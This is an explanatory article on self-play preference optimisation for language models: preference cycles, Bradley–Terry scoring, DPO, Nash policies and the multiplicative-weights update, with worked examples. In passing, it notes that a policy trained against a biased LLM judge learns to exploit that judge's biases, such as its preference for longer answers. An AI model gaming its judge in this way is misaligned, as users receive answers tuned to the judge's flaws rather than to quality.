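# Self-play preference optimisation and its convergence to a Nash equilibrium

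## What does it mean to train a language model on pairwise judgements, round after round?

Self-play preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge compares them in pairs, and training makes answers like the winners more probable. The updated model then writes new answers for the judge to compare, and the process repeats for a handful of rounds. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a model that only continues text into an assistant. Their theory comes from the study of games, with the chance that the judge prefers an answer as the payoff.

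### Policies, responses and judges

A prompt $x$ is the text a user gives the model, and a response $y$ is the whole text the model returns. The model gives every possible response a probability, and the software draws one response at random from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a rule of this kind is called a *policy*, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Training changes these probabilities, and $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$.

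A preference function $P$ represents the judge, where $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for the prompt $x$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer $y$. The probabilities for the two orderings of a pair sum to 1, so if $y$ is preferred to $y'$ with probability 0.7, $y'$ is preferred to $y$ with probability 0.3, and a response compared with an identical copy of itself gets 1/2. A policy's win rate against another policy is the probability that the judge prefers its response when a prompt is drawn and each policy generates one response to it.

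The judge may be a group of people, but they take a long time to read long answers, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes recruiting them as costly and difficult. A cheaper option is a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model instructed to choose between two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. A third option is to skip the refinement and let a strong language model judge directly.

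Language models used as judges have biases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and on up to 53% for the least consistent. Such verdicts break the rule that the two responses' win probabilities sum to 1, but averaging over both orders restores it. Averaging does not remove a preference for length. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and 57% once all summaries had to fit the same length budget. A bias that remains after averaging becomes part of $P$, and a policy trained to win under $P$ will learn to exploit it.

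### One score for each response

The simplest theory of pairwise preference supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, called a reward. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

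Some preferences cannot be represented by giving each answer a score. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers to one prompt. The first group ranks them $a, b, c$, the second $b, c, a$, and the third $c, a, b$. Two thirds of the people then prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$, which is impossible because $a$ would score higher than itself. This cycle appears only when the rankings are combined, since each person's own ranking is consistent.

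If one fits scores anyway, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds where the true odds are two to one. Unequal numbers can change the ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of beating a rival drawn from the pool that supplied the comparisons. If $c$ appears in that pool twice as often as either $a$ or $b$, and an answer against itself counts as a tie, the averages are 0.54 for $b$, 0.50 for $c$ and 0.46 for $a$. So $b$ now scores highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

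In practice, single machine judges do not seem to produce cycles very often. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four language models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts. A third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, but each document had 56 triples in which one could occur. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples on which a judge picked the same winners in both presentation orders. That figure is rough because, in the worst case, only 117 of 800 triples met this condition.

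Cycles are more likely when answers are closely matched, at least with a competent judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on about 4% of instructions when the three competing models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on more than 20% in every case. When GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were averaged over all instructions, there was no cycle among the models. Both judges are old, but the effect of closeness matters here because self-play compares a model's answers with one another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single language model may switch between several orderings, each consistent, and that the mixture produces the cycle, much as in the example of the three groups.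 None of these figures covers a population of people who disagree, which is where theory gives the most reason to expect cycles.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

Training methods usually charge a policy for moving away from some earlier one, and for that they need a measure of distance. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes it is

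$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

with the natural logarithm. Take a prompt with two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The old policy $q$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new policy $p$ says "yes" with probability 0.8. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.193$. In the other direction the value is 0.223, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when $p$ gives some probability to a response that $q$ rules out altogether.

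Total variation distance is easier to picture. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which works out as half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

In the example this is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. The distance ranges from 0 to 1. If two policies are 0.3 apart, on average over prompts, their win rates against any common opponent differ by at most 0.3.

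Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance in terms of KL divergence: $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. For the yes-or-no policies, the bound is 0.310, just above the true distance of 0.3. Because the training objective controls KL divergence, the inequality lets us bound how differently the model behaves. The bound gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2, because total variation never exceeds 1. A small total variation distance also doesn't bound the KL divergence, which can still be infinite.

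### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, collect preferences, and fit a reward model, which is a network that outputs the Bradley–Terry score $r(x,y)$. In the last phase a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly one called PPO, looks for the policy that maximises

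$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

on average over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first phase, and $\tau$ is the price of each unit of divergence from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it has seen, and without restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

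Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed to replace the last two phases with one. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of a response equals $\tau \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. One can therefore write the probability of each recorded preference in terms of the policy itself and fit the policy directly. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other, the loss to minimise is

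$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The original paper writes $\beta$ for $\tau$. At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of $y^+$ while halving that of $y^-$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with most weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so, like RLHF, it cannot represent a preference cycle.

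### A game instead of a score

Rock-paper-scissors has the same cycle, so none of its three moves is best. It is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who always plays rock will lose every game to an opponent who notices and plays paper. A *mixed strategy* gives each move a probability, and the player picks a move at random using those probabilities. Some mixed strategies are better than others. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a game on average. If the player chooses each move a third of the time, the opponent averages zero with any strategy.

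When both players choose each of the three moves with probability one third, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has one, provided the players may choose their moves at random.

Comparing two language models, or policies, can be treated as a zero-sum game in which responses are the moves and a policy's payoff is its win rate minus one half. A language model plays a mixed strategy in this game because it samples its responses at random. The equilibrium is the Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. This definition doesn't use scores, so it still applies when preferences are cyclic, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

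### Where the comparisons come from

Training methods also differ in whose responses the judge sees. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements. In offline training, such as DPO in its original form, developers collect the comparisons once and the algorithm works only from that dataset. This is simple and takes little computation, but as the policy changes, the dataset becomes less representative of the responses it now writes. In fully online training, at the other extreme, the algorithm samples responses from the latest policy, obtains judgements, makes a small update at once and then samples again. This keeps the data current, but the model and the judge must both run inside the training loop.

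Batched training lies in between, and most self-play methods for language models use it. The policy stays fixed while it generates answers to a whole dataset of prompts. Training begins only after the judge has compared these answers, and often makes several passes over the same batch. The policy can change a lot before it generates new answers.

One round of the practical algorithm of Rosset and colleagues works roughly as follows. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes several responses to each prompt. The judge, GPT-4 in their experiments, compares these responses in pairs, and the algorithm ranks each response by the share of the others it beats. Six responses make fifteen pairs, which require thirty queries if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The algorithm keeps the pairs with a clear gap between winner and loser and discards the close ones, because the loss treats every label as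 certain. Training then minimises the DPO loss on the remaining pairs, with $\pi_t$ replacing the fixed reference policy. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes the responses for the next round. Rosset and colleagues also add a GPT-4 answer to each set of candidates, so the policy learns from a teacher model's responses as well as its own.

Repeated rounds of this training don't necessarily make a policy harder to beat. Each round aims to beat the current policy, and a rock-paper-scissors player can do that forever by cycling from rock to paper to scissors, without becoming any harder to beat. We therefore need to know whether the policies, or some average of them, approach the Nash policy. That depends partly on how far each round moves the policy, since a large step may overshoot and very small steps require many rounds. Each round also supplies a limited number of judgements on a tiny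 fraction of the responses a model could write, so the trained policy is only an estimate of the one the round was meant to produce. We also need to know how many comparisons keep that error small, and whether it accumulates from one round to the next.

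## What is the Nash equilibrium of a set of preferences, and is it a good target?

In the preference game, two players each choose a whole policy. If they choose $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the first player's payoff is the win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

and the second player's payoff is $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. These payoffs sum to 1 instead of 0, which changes nobody's best choice.

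### Why a Nash policy wins at least half the time

The win probabilities for a pair of responses sum to 1, so the win rates of two policies against each other do too: $P(\pi \succ \pi') + P(\pi' \succ \pi) = 1$. The game is therefore symmetric, since both players choose from the same policies and swapping the policies swaps the payoffs. Setting $\pi' = \pi$ shows that every policy has a win rate of $P(\pi \succ \pi) = 1/2$ against itself.

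The value of the game is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. Whatever policy the first player picks, the opponent can copy it and hold the win rate to 1/2, so $\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') \le 1/2$. The first player can also copy any policy the opponent picks, so $\min_{\pi'} \max_\pi P(\pi \succ \pi') \ge 1/2$. When the number of possible responses is finite, which a limit on length ensures, these two quantities are equal by the minimax theorem, so both must be 1/2.

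A Nash policy $\pi^*$ is one that attains the first maximum:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Since the maximum is 1/2, $P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge 1/2$ for every policy $\pi'$. If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, so one policy can serve both sides, and self-play can train a single model on comparisons between its own answers. The guarantee is an average over prompts, but it also holds for each prompt separately. Otherwise, an opponent could beat $\pi^*$ on one prompt, copy it on all the others, and win overall. Exact ties between answers can produce several Nash policies, but Halpern and colleagues note that there is generally only one.

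Training will rarely reach $\pi^*$ exactly. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from it:

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1$$

The first term is the best opponent's win rate against $\pi$, and the second is $\pi$'s win rate against that opponent. If the best opponent wins 60% of comparisons, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gap is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash policy, and it cannot exceed 1. The best opponent can use a single response for each prompt, because a mixture's win rate is an average of the win rates of the responses in it.

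Several fields arrived at this equilibrium separately. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 as a way to choose between alternatives by lottery, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues called it the *von Neumann winner* in 2015, in work on learners that repeatedly pick two options and see only which one wins. Other papers call it the *minimax winner*. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models in a 2023 preprint, and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that Munos's method and its variants aim at a maximal lottery. The idea is now also used in evaluation. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, compute the equilibrium of a game whose moves are AI agents, and treat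 every agent with positive probability as a joint winner for the given task.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.6. Each entry below is the probability that the row answer beats the column answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
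| **B** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The Nash policy answers A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. To check this, let an opponent always give the same answer and work out how often it wins:

- always A: $\tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.8) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0.5$
- always B: $\tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.7) = 0.5$
- always C: $\tfrac13(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.3) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5$

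An opponent that mixes the three answers also wins exactly half the time.

C gets the largest share even though it beats only A, and by the narrowest margin in the cycle. An opponent who always answers A gains 0.3 over an even chance when it meets B and loses only 0.1 when it meets C, so the policy needs three times as much C as B to hold that opponent to an even chance. In any cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.2 for B over C, 0.1 for C over A and 0.3 for A over B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3.

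| Policy | Best reply | Win rate of the best reply | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Each answer 1/3 of the time | A | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Nash policy | any | 0.50 | 0 |

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would put A first, because its average win rate is 0.57 and the other two each have 0.47. RLHF with a negligible penalty would then train the model to answer A every time, and a rival that always answers C would beat it 60% of the time.

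Disagreement among people with consistent rankings could not produce these particular probabilities. Each ranking matches at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three probabilities sum to at most 2 for any mixture of rankings. Here they sum to 2.1, so some of the judge's own verdicts must be cyclic.

### When one answer beats all the others

Many prompts will have a *Condorcet winner*, an answer $y^*$ that beats every other answer more than half the time. Any cycles among the other answers then don't affect the equilibrium. An opponent that always answers $y^*$ wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes answers something else, because it draws when the policy answers $y^*$ and has the advantage when the policy doesn't. The only Nash policy is therefore the one that always answers $y^*$.

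The converse holds if there are no exact ties. Without a Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so an opponent can beat any policy that always gives the same answer, and the Nash policy has to mix answers. The mixture must include at least three, because an opponent could beat a mixture of two by always giving whichever of the two beats the other.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with probability 0.51 to 0.53. The Nash policy always gives the fourth answer, so the cycle among the other three has no effect. More generally, they prove that the Nash policy uses only answers from the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it. The policy may leave some members out, as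 in another example where four answers form a cycle and the policy gives three of them probability 1/3 each and the fourth probability zero.

A fitted score can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first even when preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both rivals by three votes to two, so the Nash policy always answers blue. But red wins the most head-to-head votes in total, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2. This total is called the *Borda count*. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, so RLHF would favour red. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make RLHF favour blue, even though everyone's preference between red and blue stays the same.

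Red is also a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority behind them, and critics object that it rewards blandness. Choosing the Nash policy means choosing majority rule over compromise, which is a value judgement that cannot be settled mathematically.

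Social choice theory offers some further reasons for the choice. Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings without chance can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that irrelevant options should not matter. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a version of these conditions for lotteries. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer also leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged. If a fourth answer copied A in the worked example, the two copies would share A's third, and B and C would keep their probabilities. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however small the difference.

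The Nash policy is also robust to some errors by the judge. A theorem in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) implies that the policy still finds the Condorcet winner if the judge's probabilities are wrong but fall on the correct side of one half. When the policy is a mixture, such errors can change its proportions. If the judge reported 0.9 instead of 0.8 for A over B, the mixture would move from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). For prompts without a single winner, a second theorem shows that the policy is guaranteed to stay inside the Smith set only if the judge's two probabilities for each pair also sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not ensure this, which is another reason to average over both presentation orders.

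Their theorems also show that payoffs other than the win rate have these properties. One is the log-odds, $\log\big(P(y\succ y')/P(y'\succ y)\big)$, provided no probability is exactly 0 or 1. In the worked example, this payoff gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53, close to the original mixture.

### How often do preferences form cycles?

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues divided a population among these rankings at random, with every division equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

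More answers make cycles much more likely. The main results assume that at least three labellers each draw a ranking from a *Luce model*. This model gives every answer a weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers $n$ grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers, and almost as fast as $1/n$ with a large fixed number.

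These results are weaker evidence about disagreement in a large population than they may seem. In a Luce model, the probability that a labeller ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so an unlimited population of such labellers would have no cycles. The cycles arise because a small panel compares a very large number of answers, and some of its majorities occur by chance. This is a practical problem because real datasets rely on small panels, but the number of answers may have to be very large before the limit is a good approximation. If one answer has a thousand times the weight of each rival, three labellers will usually make it the Condorcet winner until there are hundreds of thousands of rivals.

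In experiments, machine judges have produced far fewer cycles than these limits suggest. At least half of the documents in Gupta and Kumar's experiment had no cycle. Without ties, a set of answers with no cycle must have a Condorcet winner, so for each of those documents one summary beat the other seven. Cycles among whole models are even rarer. Xu and colleagues found only a few among 20 models, even when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once, in a random order.

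The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle, and this seems to be much more common than cycles. Suppose a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.7, $b$ to $c$ with probability 0.7, and $a$ to $c$ with probability 0.6. The order is consistent and $a$ is the Condorcet winner, but Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the first two probabilities would predict 0.84 for the third. Under any model that gives each item a score plus independent random noise, the third probability must be at least as large as the larger of the other two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports a test of this condition on seven open-weight models, which compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Every model violated the condition on every task by more than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and order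 of the question held fixed.

Some of these failures were full cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The same work modelled human answers to these dilemmas as a mixture of consistent orderings and needed the equivalent of about 2.6 of them. People evidently do not share one ranking, but that alone does not establish a cycle. Liu and colleagues cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, but none of these works measures how often the public's preferences among answers to one prompt form cycles.

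### Randomness, minorities and strength of preference

A mixed Nash policy gives different users different answers to the same question. In the worked example, one user in six gets B, although the judge prefers A to B four times out of five. This is a drawback for a product that people expect to be consistent. But a policy that always gave the same answer would be easier to beat, and language models already sample their responses at random. The Nash policy adds randomness only when no answer beats all the others.

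Mixing can also make the result more stable. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences over three answers form a cycle. If the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, the first answer gets the highest fitted score, and RLHF with no penalty trains the model to give it every time. If that share is slightly more than a third, the model always gives the second answer. Under the Nash policy, no answer's probability changes by more than two percentage points when the share rises from 32.3% to 34.3%.

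This stability disappears when there are only two answers. If 51% of people prefer the first, the Nash policy always gives it, and if the figure drops to 49%, the policy never does. Shi and colleagues discuss the objection that a model should not ignore 49% of the public. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they consider a *preference-matching* policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. If 51% of people prefer the first answer, this policy gives it 51% of the time and the second 49%.

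Even a mixed Nash policy need not reflect how many people rank each answer first. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers $a, b, c$, 35% rank them $b, c, a$, and 25% rank them $c, a, b$. Then $a$ beats $b$ with 65% of the votes, $b$ beats $c$ with 75%, and $c$ beats $a$ with 60%. The Nash policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so $b$ appears less often than $c$ even though 35% of people rank $b$ first and only 25% rank $c$ first.

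Shi and colleagues examined whether a different payoff could make the equilibrium match opinion. They replaced the win probability $P$ with a general function of it, $\Psi(P)$, and proved that no smooth $\Psi$ always makes the preference-matching policy the unique equilibrium. They found a payoff that has this policy as an equilibrium, but it depends on the number of possible responses, which is unknown and very large for a language model.

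Whether a policy should match the split in judges' preferences depends on the prompt. If 30% of judges prefer an answer that contains a factual error, a matching policy would repeat the error 30% of the time, so majority rule is clearly better. The objection to majority rule is stronger when the prompt asks for an opinion. That objection doesn't justify returning to ordinary RLHF, which also ends up with a single answer when its penalty for leaving the reference policy is negligible. Adding such a penalty to the game preserves some variety, but the variety comes from the reference model and may not resemble public opinion.

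Win rates also ignore how strongly people feel. If 51% of people slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer the other, the Nash policy still gives the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that changing the rule for choosing answers cannot fully solve this, because the comparisons don't record strength of preference. Two populations can produce identical percentages in every comparison and still differ in which answer gives more satisfaction overall.

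Their survey does report a partial defence, which assumes that people vote less consistently when they care less. Each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. Votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in satisfaction multiplied by a number $s$, so people vote more reliably for the answer they like better when $s$ is larger. When $s$ is large, the best possible policy gives, in the worst case, about $s/2$ times as much average satisfaction as the Nash policy. No other rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about $s$.

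The Nash policy makes the best use of limited data, but its guarantee is weak. At $s = 10$, the formula allows roughly a fivefold loss of satisfaction. Collecting better data may help more than changing the rule. Two comparisons from each person can, under some conditions, reveal a population's mix of preferences. The time people take to decide also gives some information about how much they care.

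## How does one round of self-play turn comparisons into a new policy?

A judge compares two responses at a time, but training has to raise or lower the probability of each response separately. Self-play methods therefore give every response a reward, which is its win rate against the current policy. In round $t$,

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate the reward of $y$ by sampling several responses to the same prompt from $\pi_t$ and taking the fraction that $y$ beats. The policy's own responses have an average reward of 1/2, because a policy wins half its comparisons against itself. So a reward above 1/2 means the judge tends to prefer $y$ to the policy's usual responses. The update treats each prompt separately, so most formulas below leave out $x$.

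### The policy that each round aims for

The simplest use of the reward would be to train the next policy to give the highest-reward response every time. In the worked example, training would then cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, warn that this greedy strategy is unstable. Self-play methods avoid it by charging the new policy for moving away from the old one. Each round aims for the policy that maximises

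$$P(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where $\eta$, the previous-policy penalty, is the price of one unit of KL divergence. For a single prompt, the win rate is the average reward of the responses that $\pi$ gives, so this quantity equals

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r_t(y) - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right]$$

The maximiser has an exact formula. It is the update target, written $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$ to keep it apart from $\pi_{t+1}$, the policy that training actually produces:

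$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(y)/\eta\big)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y}\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(y)/\eta\big)$$

The constant $Z_t$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms in the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r_t(y) = \eta\log\big(\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)\big) + \eta\log Z_t$. Substituting this into the sum makes the $\pi_t$ terms cancel, and what remains is

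$$\eta\log Z_t - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi_{t+1})$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \tilde\pi_{t+1}$ and negative for every other policy.

The update multiplies the odds of response $y$ against response $y'$ by $\exp\big((r_t(y)-r_t(y'))/\eta\big)$. If the reward of $y$ is 0.1 higher, its odds grow by a factor of 1.22 when $\eta = 0.5$ and by a factor of 7.4 when $\eta = 0.05$. If $\pi_t$ gives a response probability zero, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

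### One round by hand

In the worked example, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.6. Let the first policy give each answer a third of the time, and let $\eta = 0.5$. The reward of A is the average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\eta)$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.567 | 3.106 | 0.379 |
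| B | 0.333 | 0.467 | 2.543 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.467 | 2.543 | 0.310 |

Here $Z_1$ is 2.731, the average of the three exponential factors. The new policy's win rate over its predecessor is the average reward under the new probabilities, $0.379(0.567) + 0.621(0.467) \approx 0.505$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the new policy would answer A 79% of the time and have a win rate of 0.545, close to the 0.567 of a policy that always answers A.

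The rewards change in the next round because the opponent has changed. Against the new policy, A's reward is 0.562, B's is 0.448 and C's is 0.476. B and C had equal rewards in the first round, but C beats A and B loses to A, so C gains once A becomes more common.

This dependence on the opponent separates self-play from ordinary RLHF, although both give each response a single number. A Bradley–Terry reward model has one fixed ranking, whereas the ranking in self-play can change from round to round. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that standard RLHF or DPO might therefore also find the equilibrium on average, if developers kept collecting comparisons from the latest policy and refitted the rewards often enough.

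### Why one player is enough

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the formula for the update target in 1997 as an algorithm called Hedge. In 1999 they applied the same idea to repeated games under the name *multiplicative weights*. A player keeps a weight for every possible move. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by an exponential function of what that move would have earned, then rescales the weights into probabilities.

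If every round reaches its target exactly, the weights keep a running total:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(y)\right)$$

A response becomes common by doing well against the whole sequence of past policies, so one good round has a limited effect. Its probability also depends on the starting policy, $\pi_1$. Theoretical versions usually start by giving all responses equal probability, whereas in practice $\pi_1$ is a fine-tuned language model. A good response that this model almost never writes needs a large total reward before it becomes common.

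The traditional way to solve a zero-sum game with such an algorithm is to run two learners against each other, whose average strategies then approach an equilibrium. With language models, this means keeping two large networks in memory and training each against a moving opponent, which is known to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough for the preference game, and their method, SPO, trains a single policy against itself.

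Their proof goes by induction. Suppose two learners start from the same policy, and each computes the reward of every response against the other's current policy. Both get the same rewards, because their policies are identical and the probabilities for the two orderings of a pair sum to 1. They then apply the same rule to these rewards, so their next policies are identical too. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the second learner is redundant. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to learning rules that use randomness. It also covers any *no-regret* rule, such as multiplicative weights. Under a no-regret rule, the learner's average payoff in the long run is at least as good as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

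The induction can fail for a judge that favours whichever response it reads first, unless developers average each verdict over both presentation orders.

The papers scale the update differently. SPO puts preferences on a scale from −1 to 1 and multiplies them by a step size, while the formula above divides them by a penalty $\eta$. An SPO step size of 1 gives the same update as $\eta = 0.5$.

### A sum over every possible response

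$Z_t$ is easy to compute for three answers, but for a language model it is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Every term in the sum also contains a reward, which is an average over possible opposing responses.

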